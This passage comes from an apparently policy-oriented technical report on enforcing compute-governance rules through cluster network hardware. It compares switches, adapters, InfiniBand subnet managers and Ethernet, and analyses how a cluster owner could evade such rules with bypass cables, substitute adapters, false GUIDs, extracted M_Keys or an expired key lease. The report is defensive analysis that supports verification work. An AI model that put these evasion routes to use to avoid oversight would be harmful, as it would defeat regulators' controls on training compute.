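Having fewer devices reduces the work of installation and updates more than the work of random inspections. To exempt about 500 accelerators from a rule, the owner of the 10,368-accelerator cluster would have to alter either about 500 adapters or seven leaf switches, which is about 5% of the devices in either case. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, a verifier would have to inspect 59 random adapters or 50 random leaves. Switches have a clearer advantage if the verifier wants certainty, because it could inspect all 144 leaves but would struggle to inspect every adapter.

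### Inside a B300 SuperPOD

NVIDIA (2025) publishes a full parts list for one version of its DGX B300 SuperPOD, a standard cluster design. This version has 256 servers with eight GPUs each, or 2,048 GPUs. Its scale-out Ethernet network has two planes, and each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s connection to each plane.

| Equipment | Number |
|---|---|
| Scale-out leaves | 64 |
| Scale-out spines | 32 |
| Scale-out adapters | 2,048 |
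| DPUs | 512 |
| Storage switches, InfiniBand option | 28 |
| Front-end switches | 6 |
| Appliances that manage the InfiniBand storage network | 2 |

The adapter count is inferred from the 2,048 transceivers on the GPU side of the scale-out network. Each server has two BlueField-3 DPUs, which connect to the storage and front-end networks. At least 33 additional slow switches link the management ports of all this equipment.

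With two planes, each 64-port switch works as a 128-port switch at half the speed per port. The formulas then give 256 leaf switches and 128 spine switches for a full network of 8,192 GPUs, which matches NVIDIA's figures for its 1,024-server version. The 256-server version has the same ratio, about 21 GPUs per switch.

AMD arrives at this ratio too. In a price comparison of networks for 32,000 GPUs, it counts 1,000 leaves and 500 spines. The agreement isn't a coincidence, because in a two-tier network without oversubscription:

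accelerators per switch = switch capacity / (3 × network bandwidth per accelerator)

NVIDIA's design has 51.2 Tbit/s switches and 0.8 Tbit/s per GPU, and one of the networks in AMD's comparison doubles both figures. Faster adapters reduce the advantage of having fewer switches to govern, unless switch speeds increase as much. AMD's latest racks offer up to 2.4 Tbit/s per GPU, which would lower the ratio to about 14 with 102.4 Tbit/s switches.

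A rule enforced only in the SuperPOD's spines could miss a lot of traffic. The servers come in groups of 64, and within a group, adapters in the same position in each server connect to the same leaf in each plane, so a GPU can reach its counterparts in the other 63 servers without using a spine. NVLink connects it to the other seven GPUs in its own server. All 512 GPUs in a group could therefore sum their gradients through leaves and NVLink alone.

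If the enforcer also wanted to stop the owner from sending gradients over the storage or front-end networks, it would have to govern 130 switches in total. If it used the servers' adapters and DPUs instead, it would have to govern 2,560 devices, about 20 times as many.

The two management appliances run NVIDIA's UFM software, which includes a subnet manager. But they manage only the storage network, and an operator who chooses the Ethernet storage option doesn't need them. If the B300's scale-out network is also Ethernet, no subnet manager controls the links that carry the gradients. NVIDIA also offers the B300 with an InfiniBand scale-out network.

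### What Ethernet has instead of a subnet manager

An Ethernet port normally works without authorization. The link comes up once the devices at both ends agree on a signal, and the switch then starts forwarding packets.

In most large Ethernet fabrics, the switches work out routes among themselves using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet providers also use. Each switch sends its neighbours the addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass these on, and every switch builds its own forwarding table from what it receives. If a link fails, the switches at either end withdraw the routes that depended on it, and the other switches recalculate theirs.

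The operator can still monitor the network centrally with NVIDIA's NetQ software, which reports on the health of the fabric and the AI workload in real time. The operator can also separate groups of machines with VXLAN, which wraps each packet in an outer packet with a segment label. NVIDIA uses VXLAN in the SuperPOD to keep user traffic apart from equipment-management traffic on the switches they share. The leaf switches add and remove the wrapping, so the server doesn't have to. An enforcer could assign the two groups in the earlier licence to separate segments.

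An Ethernet fabric keeps working if its monitoring software stops, and an owner could leave some switches unmonitored. InfiniBand makes it harder to leave switches out, because the subnet manager must map every port it brings into service. With Ethernet, a verifier would have to check the controller's list of switches against the racks and cables.

#### Routes chosen by the adapter

OpenAI and Microsoft have moved routing out of the switches altogether in their largest training clusters. They use Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that runs on the adapters and spreads each transfer over many paths. Araujo and colleagues turned off BGP because it interfered with MRC. When a link failed, MRC moved traffic to other paths within microseconds, and then BGP changed the routes again. MRC now works with fixed routes:

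1. When a connection starts, the adapter looks up the destination in a configuration file and prepares a set of paths, typically 128 to 256.
2. It picks a different path for each packet and writes the sequence of switches into the packet's destination address.
3. Each switch recognises its own identifier, removes it to expose the next one, and looks up the exit port in a fixed table.
4. If the network loses a packet, the adapter stops using that path and sends test packets to find out whether it still works.

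*SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, reports that Oracle also uses this arrangement. It describes the switches as doing simple forwarding and keeping no record of individual flows.

This strengthens the case for enforcing rules at the adapter, since the adapter already decides where each packet goes. An enforcer could, for example, remove forbidden destinations from the configuration file. But the owner controls that file and the programs that map the network. OpenAI runs one such program on every server to find broken links. Araujo and colleagues prefer its results to the switches' own measurements because the test packets show directly which paths work. A verifier would have less reason to trust those results, for the same reason Sarbakysh and Moskvin called their host-based monitor spoofable.

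The fixed tables in the switches might be more useful to a verifier. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that the operator sets each table when it first configures the switch and never changes it. A verifier could therefore record a hash of each table at installation and investigate any later difference. With BGP, the tables change whenever a link fails, so most differences would not be signs of tampering.

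A rule built into a network that uses the MRC protocol would need several versions, because MRC runs on adapters from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, and three switch operating systems support its fixed routes. For InfiniBand, an enforcer would mostly have to deal with NVIDIA.

#### Port authentication

Ethernet also has an optional way to admit only approved machines, a standard called IEEE 802.1X:

1. The link comes up, but the switch accepts only login messages from the new machine.
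2. The machine presents a credential, such as a digital certificate.
3. The switch passes the login messages to a central authentication server, which checks the credential.
4. If the server approves, the switch opens the port, and it can also assign the machine to a particular segment.

The authentication server would give an Ethernet cluster a single list of approved machines, much like the static topology file in InfiniBand. A certificate can also be better proof of identity than a GUID, because the machine must use a private key that it never sends over the network. If a secure chip holds the key, the owner can't easily copy it to another machine.

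Companies mostly use 802.1X in offices and on campuses, and NVIDIA's B300 design doesn't mention it. The operator has to turn it on at each port and could turn it off. 802.1X checks a machine when it logs in but doesn't check each packet that follows, so an unapproved machine could share an approved machine's connection. Encrypting the link with MACsec, a related standard, makes this harder. Neither standard limits how much data an approved machine sends or shows whether it is training a model.

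### Managers inside racks and in Google's pods

Scale-up networks often have a central manager, even when they use Ethernet. NVIDIA adapted the subnet manager in its newer NVLink switches from its InfiniBand software. AMD connects the 72 GPUs in its Helios rack over Ethernet, and its Fabric Manager helps set up the network, place jobs and collect measurements. Customers can divide the rack into isolated groups of GPUs.

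Each of these managers typically covers one server or rack. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would have 144 of them, and none would control the traffic between racks. They could help enforce a rule about how many GPUs in a rack may work together, but enforcing a rule on larger runs would still require the scale-out network.

Their importance will grow with the size of the scale-up networks. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group forecasts in *AI Back-end Switch Sales to Approach $1 Trillion* (2026) that scale-up networks will account for more than half of spending on switches for AI clusters by 2030. NVLink dominates today, but the firm expects Ethernet to lead by then. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Marvell stopped developing switches for UALink, a rival to NVLink, because its main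 customers had chosen Ethernet. An enforcer may therefore have to work with a different manager from each accelerator maker, all running over similar Ethernet hardware.

Google's TPU pods have an unusual form of central control. Google builds a pod from blocks of 64 chips and connects the blocks through optical circuit switches, which use movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another. Control software sets the mirrors to join the blocks that a job needs. In its fourth TPU generation, Google connected 4,096 chips this way with 48 optical switches, about 85 chips per switch.

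If the mirrors provide no path between two blocks, their chips can't exchange data over that network, whatever the software on the chips does. This resembles the mechanical switch in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, except that software can move the mirrors at any time. The optical switch can't read packets, so it can't check a key or distinguish gradients from other traffic. It has no control over the connections among the 64 chips within a block, which are fixed.

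### How much compute has a subnet manager

InfiniBand has lost its lead in AI clusters within about two years. In late 2023 it had over 80% of the market for AI back-end networks, the industry's term for the networks that join accelerators, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). The figure comes from Dell'Oro, as do most of the later ones:

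| Period | Ethernet's position |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 20% of the market |
| 2025 | More than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters |
| First quarter of 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Second quarter of 2026 | A larger lead, with no percentage published |

Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026) attributes the change to larger clusters and to supply shortages, which make operators want several vendors. Even so, InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while Ethernet sales more than doubled, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that Ethernet pulled further ahead in the second quarter.

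Dell'Oro Group's most recent release, *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026), links the latest growth to scale-up networks entering volume production. Total Ethernet sales will therefore now be a poorer guide to the scale-out networks where Ethernet and InfiniBand compete.

Sales are an imperfect measure of compute. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, suspects that higher component prices explain a good part of the growth in Ethernet revenue. The number of ports would more closely reflect the number of accelerators. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who put Ethernet's share of ports well above 50% and heading for 70–80%.

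#### The largest clusters

Ethernet is more common in the biggest training clusters than in the market as a whole. OpenAI uses MRC, which runs over Ethernet, in all its largest supercomputers with NVIDIA's GB200 chips, including the one that Oracle built in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers also use MRC. Araujo and colleagues report measurements from a training run on about 75,000 GPUs on one of these networks. xAI built Colossus 1 with NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet.

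Dell'Oro Group also names Amazon and Meta among the companies adopting Ethernet, though this doesn't show which network each of their sites uses. Google also buys Ethernet switches, according to insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025), but its TPU pods use Google's own links and optical switches.

#### An estimate

If Ethernet has about two-thirds of current switch sales, InfiniBand has at most about a third. Three adjustments turn this into a rough estimate for compute:

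- **Older clusters raise it.** Suppose the world's AI compute has doubled every year since the end of 2023, so that clusters from before then hold an eighth of today's total. If InfiniBand connects 80% of that eighth and a third of everything since, its overall share is about 39%.
- **Upgrades lower it.** Dell'Oro believes that much of InfiniBand's growth in early 2026 came from operators upgrading existing clusters. New switches in an old cluster increase sales without necessarily adding accelerators.
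- **Google's pods lower it too.** They contain a great deal of compute, but the links between their chips don't go through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches.

A rule that depended on InfiniBand subnet managers could therefore cover perhaps a third of the world's AI compute. It would cover much less of the compute used for the largest training runs, because it would not apply to OpenAI's and Microsoft's biggest clusters. Many of the clusters it covered would belong to scientific computing labs, where Morgan says InfiniBand may still be the preferred network.

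## Replacing or going around the enforcing device

If a rule relied on the subnet manager, the owner of an InfiniBand cluster could escape it by changing to Ethernet. NVIDIA's recent ConnectX adapters can generally run either protocol, so the owner could buy Ethernet switches, change a setting on the adapters and do without a subnet manager. The accelerators would work as before. A rule enforced in the network therefore has to work even if the owner replaces the enforcing device or sends gradients by another route.

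### Buying a different switch

A switch is a separate box connected by standard cables. The accelerator sends its data to an adapter, and neither normally checks who made the switch or what software it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. An adapter that did check might therefore notice a new leaf switch, but not a new spine switch.

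Ethernet buyers can choose among several switch suppliers. NVIDIA's B300 SuperPOD uses switches with a capacity of 51.2 Tbit/s. Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all sell switch chips with that capacity, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 has twice as much. Manufacturers such as Accton and Celestica put chips of this kind into unbranded switches that can run SONiC, an open-source operating system. An owner that gave up NVIDIA's switches would lose some of Spectrum-X's congestion control, which needs the switch and the SuperNIC to work together, but the adapters could still exchange packets.

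NVIDIA is the only major maker of current InfiniBand switches, so an owner that couldn't buy from it would have to look for second-hand equipment. Older switches run at 100 or 200 Gbit/s per port, compared with 400 or 800 for newer ones, and newer adapters can usually slow down to match.

Cutting port speed from 400 to 100 Gbit/s would make each training step only about 10% longer in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model. With eight 400 Gbit/s ports per server, each step takes 20 seconds of computing and 0.7 seconds for a ring all-reduce. At 100 Gbit/s per port, the all-reduce would take 2.8 seconds, so the whole step would take 22.8 seconds instead of 20.7.

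An owner in China could also buy from domestic suppliers. Huawei and H3C sell Ethernet switches for AI clusters, and the chipmaker Centec offers a 25.6 Tbit/s switch chip. In a network like the B300 SuperPOD's, a switch with that capacity would serve about 11 accelerators instead of 21, so the owner would need roughly twice as many switches.

#### Export controls

American export controls block few of these sources. The main classes for AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, use what Ansari calls performance thresholds. These thresholds concern processing power, so the classes most likely don't cover an ordinary switch or adapter.

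The October 2022 chip controls depended partly on network speed, applying to powerful chips that could exchange at least 600 GB of data a second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower NVLink connections, and the Commerce Department dropped the speed test in October 2023.

Two other provisions can apply to network equipment. Class 4A003.g in the US control list covers equipment specially designed to combine computers over external links faster than 2 GB/s. It exempts "network access controllers", so it may cover some cluster switches but probably not adapters. The other provision restricts almost any item under US export jurisdiction, including switches and adapters, if it is going into a supercomputer in China. How a product is treated depends on its classification, buyer and use. Neither provision would stop a Chinese owner from buying a Chinese switch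 with Chinese chips.

### Buying a different adapter

Replacing an adapter may be easy or very difficult, depending on the server:

| Server | Position of the scale-out adapters | What a replacement involves |
|---|---|---|
| Typical H100 server | Removable cards or modules | Fitting another card |
| HGX B300 | On the board that holds the GPUs | Reworking the board, or using a spare slot |
| GB300 NVL72 | Usually on separate boards in the tray | Finding a board that fits |
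| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Probably on removable modules | Finding a module that fits |

The HGX B300 design suits an enforcer best because its ConnectX-8 chips also link the GPUs to the server's main processors, so an owner can't simply remove them. Intel's Gaudi 3 goes further by putting 24 Ethernet ports on the accelerator, which leaves no separate adapter to replace.

NVIDIA's GPUs can work with other makers' network adapters, which can read GPU memory directly through an interface called GPUDirect RDMA. Amazon rents out GB200 systems with its own adapters, and the MRC protocol in OpenAI's largest clusters also runs on adapters from AMD and Broadcom. The obstacle to replacing the adapter in a newer server is therefore mostly physical.

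Routine repairs could hide a forbidden replacement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any list of approved devices has to allow for replacements. If 2% of devices failed each year, the earlier cluster with 10,368 adapters and 216 switches would need about four new adapters a week but only about four new switches a year. An inspector could attend every switch replacement but would struggle to do the same for adapters.

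### Sending gradients another way

The owner can also leave the approved devices in place and avoid them.

| Route | Rule in the scale-out switches | Rule in the scale-out adapters | What an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network with its own adapters | Avoided | Avoided | Extra cards, switches and cables |
| Direct cable between approved adapters | Avoided | Still applies | A cable that doesn't lead to a switch |
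| Front-end or storage network | Avoided | Avoided, unless the rule also covers DPUs | Unusually high traffic counts |
| False GUID | May be deceived | May be deceived if it relies on GUIDs | Serial numbers that don't match the records |

#### A second network

A second network can be slower than the first. In the earlier licence example, a second network with one 400 Gbit/s port per server would need 128 adapters and six 64-port switches. An all-reduce over it would take 5.6 seconds instead of 0.7, making each step about 24% longer.

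This is not much equipment for a cluster of 1,024 accelerators, but it would be hard to hide. An inspector who opened any server would find the extra card, and the technicians who installed the cards would know about them. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification. They caution that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices the owner has and how loyal they are.

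#### A bridge between two groups

An owner that only wants to join the two licensed groups needs much less, because each group can sum its own gradients over the approved fabric and then exchange only the totals with the other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters.

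One 400 Gbit/s cable could carry the 140 GB totals in both directions in 2.8 seconds, which would make each step about 14% longer. If the adapters at both ends still applied the rule, they would block the transfer, so the owner would have to alter both or install two more.

Random inspection works badly against a bridge. If the owner has altered only two adapters out of 1,024, the earlier sample of 59 has an 11% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the verifier would need to inspect nearly 800. Leaf switches that check partition keys would stop two altered adapters from communicating across the fabric, but they can't block traffic over a direct cable between them. Counting every cable would be a better defence.

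#### Networks that are already there

Sending the gradients over the front-end network requires no new equipment. If each server has a 400 Gbit/s front-end link, the all-reduce takes 5.6 seconds, the same as on the small second network. But if the servers have DPUs, the DPUs usually handle this traffic and could limit it. The servers could use the storage network in a similar way, but this would take longer if they had to write the gradients to files and read them back.

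An owner could also avoid a limit on the accelerators' direct links by sending data through the server's main processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* predicts that this would slow training and suggests adding delay to that path as a further deterrent. That delay would presumably affect permitted jobs too.

Training methods that need less bandwidth make slow routes more useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. With that reduction, each server in the example would send an average of 2.8 GB per step. A 1 Gbit/s link could carry this in about 22 seconds, so the job would take roughly twice as long as on the approved fabric.

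Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It remains unclear how well such methods work for frontier models, but an enforcer can't assume a slow network is harmless.

### What a GUID proves

NVIDIA describes the GUID as an identifier maintained by hardware, which makes impersonation harder. But it also warns that an untrusted adapter could report a false GUID or even identify itself as a switch. The subnet manager has no independent way to verify what the adapter reports.

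NVIDIA's software looks for duplicate GUIDs and isolates the devices that report them. This can expose a device using a copied GUID, but it can also cut the genuine adapter off from the network. It doesn't help if the owner has already removed the genuine adapter.

The static topology file is stronger because it links each GUID to a particular switch port, so it should catch an approved GUID that appears on the wrong port. However, a substitute adapter that reported the old GUID from the old port would match the file. The file was meant to protect a cloud company from a compromised server, and that company, unlike a verifier, normally knows which cards its technicians have fitted.

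Even a genuine GUID identifies only the adapter. An approved server could relay traffic for an unapproved server behind it, and the subnet manager would detect only the approved adapter.

InfiniBand's keys don't solve the problem either, because they work like passwords. A certificate, which 802.1X can use, would be better evidence, especially if a secure chip held its private key. Ansari also mentions that a chip registry could be based on physical unclonable functions, which identify a chip through tiny manufacturing differences, but says their security and feasibility need more research.

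### Devices that check each other

Proposals for stronger checks mostly concern the accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes one design in which each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of others before exchanging data. Each accelerator communicates with only a limited number of others, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can authorise a higher limit.

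Baker and colleagues consider a cluster that mixes compliant chips with chips that keep no records. They propose that each compliant chip require a certificate signed by the verifier before it works with another chip. The chips could then encrypt the connection, or challenge each other occasionally, to make sure nobody has changed the device at the other end.

The same idea could protect a rule in the switches. An adapter would ask its leaf switch for a signed statement of its identity and firmware, and refuse to send data if the statement was missing or wrong. The leaf could ask the adapter for one too, and could check the spines on the adapter's behalf. No manufacturer appears to sell a complete system of this kind, although many of the parts exist:

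| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Attestation of an adapter's firmware | Available in some products |
| Certificate login at an Ethernet port (802.1X) | Available |
| Encryption of each Ethernet link (MACsec) | Available |
| List of permitted InfiniBand cables | Available |
| Adapter that refuses an unattested switch | Possible extension of existing proposals |
| Accelerator that accepts a limited number of approved peers | Proposed |
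| Encrypted links with keys under a regulator's control | Proposed |

The kind of encryption determines which device it protects. MACsec encrypts each link, so a switch needs a key to read a packet and forward it. If only approved switches had keys, the owner couldn't insert an unapproved one. End-to-end encryption gives keys only to the adapters, so it can exclude an unapproved adapter, but any switch can carry the encrypted packets. It also prevents the switches from adding up gradients, so SHARP wouldn't work.

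In commercial products, the owner or its customer normally controls the keys. To enforce a rule, the verifier would have to ensure that only approved devices could obtain the keys and that the owner couldn't copy them from those devices.

#### The adapter still has to stay in place

An adapter that rejects unapproved switches is of little use if the owner can replace it, so the accelerator would have to check the adapter. A standard for connections inside servers, TDISP, already lets a protected virtual machine verify a device before giving it access to private memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support this type of protection. But the software in the virtual machine decides which devices to accept, and an owner running its own job could accept any device or leave the protection off.

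The rule would be binding only if the accelerator's firmware required an approved adapter. The accelerator is the hardest of these parts to replace, but the rule would then depend on the accelerator as well as the network. Scher and Thiergart estimate that limits built into chips would take three to five years to put in place, because owners would have to replace their hardware.

Security features also fail. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD. These are server processor technologies, but an owner with an adapter or switch in its own building has plenty of time to look for similar flaws in it.

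### Seals, inventories and port counts

Simpler physical checks would catch many of the substitutions and extra routes. A verifier could record the serial number and position of every switch, put seals on the servers, and block unused ports. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures for their own monitoring devices, with routine inspections of a random sample. The same precautions could protect adapters, as long as the owner had an approved way to open a server for repairs.

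Port counts are especially useful because an inspector can count ports without opening a server. In the licence example, the 128 servers should have 1,024 cables leading to listed leaf ports. A missing cable might mean a fault, and an extra one needs an explanation. The inspector would also have to count the front-end and storage cables and compare their traffic with the declared work.

A count doesn't show what happens afterward, so the verifier would also need cameras like those Scher and Thiergart propose. Counts and cameras still wouldn't rule out hidden transmitters and cables, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues don't try to solve.

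A substitute may also look genuine. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of hardware checks that lists replacing the silicon inside a chip's package as a possible attack. According to the survey, no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. A seal shows only that nobody has opened a box since the inspector sealed it, so it would not reveal a wrong chip that was already inside.

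### Ranking the two points

With a cooperative owner, switches are the first choice for enforcing rules. The owner has no reason to replace either the switches or the server adapters, and its customers can't reach the switches or plug in a cable, even if they control whole servers. Switches are also easier to keep track of than adapters, and repairs change their inventory less often.

**Against an owner who cheats secretly, the adapter ranks first in servers like the HGX B300, and the switch ranks first in servers with removable cards.** An owner can bypass a switch with a direct cable, but an adapter on the GPU board still handles the traffic on that cable. If the adapter is a removable card, the owner can replace it out of sight during a repair, while a new switch or a strange cable is easier to spot from the aisle. The adapter's advantage also depends on the rule running on the scale-out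 adapters, not just on a front-end DPU.

Against an openly defiant owner, adapters are a better enforcement point than switches, but they would only cause delay. Such an owner can ignore seals and inventories and can get Ethernet switches from several sources. Replacing the adapters on the GPU boards would take longer than replacing switches, particularly if the accelerators worked only with approved adapters. Current accelerators don't have this restriction, so the owner could put other adapters in whatever slots it had and train more slowly.

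## Who controls the subnet manager and the adapter

Even if every switch, adapter and cable is genuine, an owner may be able to escape a rule by having its staff log in to the subnet manager or the DPUs and change the settings. A rule therefore holds only if someone other than the owner controls the passwords and keys.

### The manager is ordinary software

NVIDIA's UFM uses a version of OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager that anyone can install on a Linux server with an InfiniBand adapter. Red Hat's *InfiniBand subnet manager* warns that OpenSM has limited features and no active upstream development. OpenSM can still assign addresses, set routes and create partitions, so an owner could keep a cluster running without NVIDIA's version.

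The administrator can also read the keys. According to Debian's *opensm* manual, the M_Key that protects each port's settings comes from a configuration file, and OpenSM saves the keys it has assigned in another. NVIDIA's *UFM-SDN App CLI Guide* lists a command that displays the "seed" for the M_Keys. Even if the software generates random keys, the manager has to store them to use them, so someone with full control of its server can probably extract them.

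Most clusters have several subnet managers, which elect a master by priority and then by GUID. By default, a UFM standby checks the master every 10 seconds and treats it as down after four failed checks, so a takeover should begin after about 40 seconds.

The SM_Key and the list of permitted managers stop an intruder from winning this election, but not the administrator, who chooses the key and writes the list. The administrator can install a manager that merges groups A and B from the earlier licence by copying the keys to another server, adding that server to the list and shutting down the approved manager.

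The adapter setting that blocks management packets has the same weakness, because an administrator can turn it off with one command on the server. Another NVIDIA setting, Secure Host, prevents this, but it is meant for cloud companies whose customers fully control a rented server. The cloud company decides whether to use it.

### What happens when the manager stops

A regulator may not be able to end a running job by stopping the InfiniBand subnet manager. The network needs the manager to start up and to adapt to changes, but once the manager has configured the switches and adapters, they can forward packets without it.

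OpenSM has an option to configure the network once and then exit, which leaves the ports active, according to Debian. Johnson (2019), in *infiniband fabric instability effects*, a mailing-list post from Brown University, writes that without a manager existing servers keep working but newly started ones get no address. In a reply, Buzzard (2019) recalls switching managers with dozens of parallel jobs running and no interruption. Johnson cautions, however, that traffic may pause while a restarted manager rebuilds the routes.

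A network that restarts without a subnet manager, however, carries no traffic. NVIDIA's support staff confirm this in jyh's *Opensm was dead*, a forum thread about a system that had apparently rebooted.

The M_Key lease period could be mistaken for a timer that shuts down an unmanaged network. It actually helps a new manager take over when the old one has failed or someone has lost the keys:

1. When a port rejects a management request for lack of the right M_Key, it starts a countdown, unless the lease period is zero.
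2. A working manager answers with the right key, which stops the countdown. Its regular sweeps do so too.
3. If the countdown reaches zero, the port drops to protection level 0, which exposes the key.

This procedure does not close the port to data. Foraker's *IB/qib* describes a fix to a Linux InfiniBand driver. Before the fix, another request with a wrong key could cancel the countdown and leave the protection in force. The fix made the driver comply with the specification, which requires the protection to lapse.

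OpenSM's default lease is zero, which means the protection never lapses. UFM's default is 60 seconds, the value NVIDIA recommends, but the lease has no effect until the operator turns on M_Keys. A new manager without the keys has to recover the network one level of switches at a time, which should take about five minutes at most in a two-tier network with a 60-second lease.

| Event | Servers already running | New or restarted servers |
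|---|---|---|
| Master fails and a standby takes over | Keep communicating, perhaps with a pause | Join once the standby configures them |
| All managers stop | Keep communicating | Get no address |
| M_Key lease expires | Should keep communicating | Still need a manager |
| Whole network restarts without a manager | Can't communicate | Can't communicate |

### A licence that runs out

If a company's training licence ends at midnight, the subnet manager could then remove the company's ports from their partition, which would stall the training job. But if the company disconnects the manager and its standbys before midnight, the ports stay in the partition and the job continues.

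Without the subnet manager, the network would deteriorate only slowly. If 2% of the 1,024 adapters in the earlier licence example failed each year, the company would lose one about every 18 days. Any server that restarted would also drop off the network. Some NVIDIA switches can route around a failed link without the manager, and the company could run its own copy of OpenSM for a few minutes whenever it needed to reconnect a server.

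A rule that keeps groups A and B apart can survive the loss of the manager, unlike a rule about expiry, because the partition keys stay in the switches and adapters when the manager stops. An owner that wanted to join the two groups would have to get a manager with the right keys running again.

Expired commercial software licences don't stop traffic either, as far as their documentation shows. NVIDIA's *Licensing* explains that UFM keeps working for two months after a subscription expires, then blocks its web interface and the REST APIs that other programs use to control it. The page mentions no effect on the subnet manager or on traffic. This would be the wrong penalty for a verifier, which could lose access to UFM's reports while the job kept running. Broadcom's *What is the impact when NSX license Expired?* describes a similar policy for NSX, which manages networks of virtual machines.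 The machines stay reachable, but the customer can't change the settings.

An expiry rule needs ports that close unless someone renews their permission. For instance, each leaf port could hold a 24-hour permission, which the manager could renew every hour with a message signed by the regulator. If the permission expired, the port would return to the Initialize state and carry only management packets. The switch would have to count the hours itself, since an owner could set back an ordinary clock. No current InfiniBand switch appears to offer this, and a broken manager or a lost connection to the regulator could halt an honest owner's run.

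A manager's absence can have stronger effects in scale-up networks. DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* warns that jobs on several NVLink-connected GPUs fail to start if NVIDIA's Fabric Manager isn't running. NVIDIA's *fabric manager user guide* also lists a setting for what happens to running GPU jobs when Fabric Manager stops. An enforcer would want a setting like this in the scale-out network, but one that the owner does not control.

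### Two precedents from Oracle

Oracle has sold a stronger version of the M_Key and patented limits on where subnet managers may run. Both measures protect the network's administrator from other people.

The first, the secret M_Key, appears in Oracle's *Sun Datacenter InfiniBand Switch 36 HTML Document Collection for Firmware Version 2.1*. A device may reveal an ordinary "readable" key to anyone who asks over the network, but it reveals a secret key only to a requester that already knows it. Oracle built this to guard against a "rogue Subnet Manager" that an intruder might use to take over the network. The administrator creates up to ten keys on the master, which copies them to the standbys, so an owner that wanted to break a rule would already have the keys.

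Johnsen, Holen and Moxnes (2014), in *System and method for providing restrictions on the location of peer subnet*, the Oracle patent, address clusters whose servers have different administrators. In a basic InfiniBand network, they observe, there is no fundamental difference between full control of a server and access to the network's configuration. Their solution works as follows:

- A manager checks where another manager is running before sending it any secret key. By default, it trusts switches and distrusts adapters in servers.
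- A configuration file can override this for particular devices, identified by GUID.
- The managers can also prove their identities with public and private keys, so they don't have to rely on what an adapter reports about itself.
- A trusted manager won't take part in an election with an untrusted one. It takes control of whatever part of the network it can manage.

Trusting the switches makes sense when tenants control the servers and a separate team controls the switches, but it doesn't help a regulator when one company controls both and can edit the configuration file. The patent assumes that only authorised administrators can reach the switches' separate management connections.

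But if the regulator, or the owner and regulator jointly, decided which managers received certificates, the public-key check could stop the owner's staff from creating a new trusted manager by editing a file. The staff could still operate the network. For this to work, the switches and adapters would also have to refuse settings from a manager without a certificate.

### Taking the manager out of the owner's sole control

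An enforcer could run the subnet manager on a sealed device that can attest to its software, such as a dedicated DPU or a suitable switch. NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager* describes a manager built into its switches that supports up to 2,048 nodes. That is enough for the licence example, whether the nodes are its 128 servers or its 1,024 adapters.

The device would generate the M_Keys at random and never display them. The owner could propose a new partition file, but the device would load it only if the regulator had signed it. A verifier could check the device's attestation to confirm which program was enforcing the file.

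#### How the owner could respond

If the owner started another copy of OpenSM, the ports would at first reject its changes because it lacked the M_Keys. But the owner could unplug the approved device and send a request with a wrong key to start the lease countdown. With NVIDIA's recommended lease, the first ports' keys would become readable after a minute.

Setting the lease to zero would close this route, but if the approved device broke and nobody had another copy of the keys, a new manager couldn't change the settings. The regulator would need at least one sealed standby with the same keys, much as Oracle's master shares its secret keys with the standbys.

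The owner might also restart the switches and adapters to try to erase their keys. Oracle's setup procedure turns on "M_Key persistence", which presumably preserves the key through a restart. Johnsen and colleagues also describe setting a switch's key over its separate management connection, so that the key is already in place when the InfiniBand links come up. Both methods would help, as long as the owner didn't control the management connection.

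The hardest problem is that M_Keys work as passwords, and the manager includes them in its packets. An owner could record them by tapping a cable near the manager, without opening the sealed device. NVIDIA's software can replace the keys as often as every 10 minutes, but a stolen key would still work until the next change. Fixing this would require switch and adapter firmware that accepts signed instructions instead of passwords, with a serial number in each instruction so that the owner can't replay an old one.

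#### Who signs the policy

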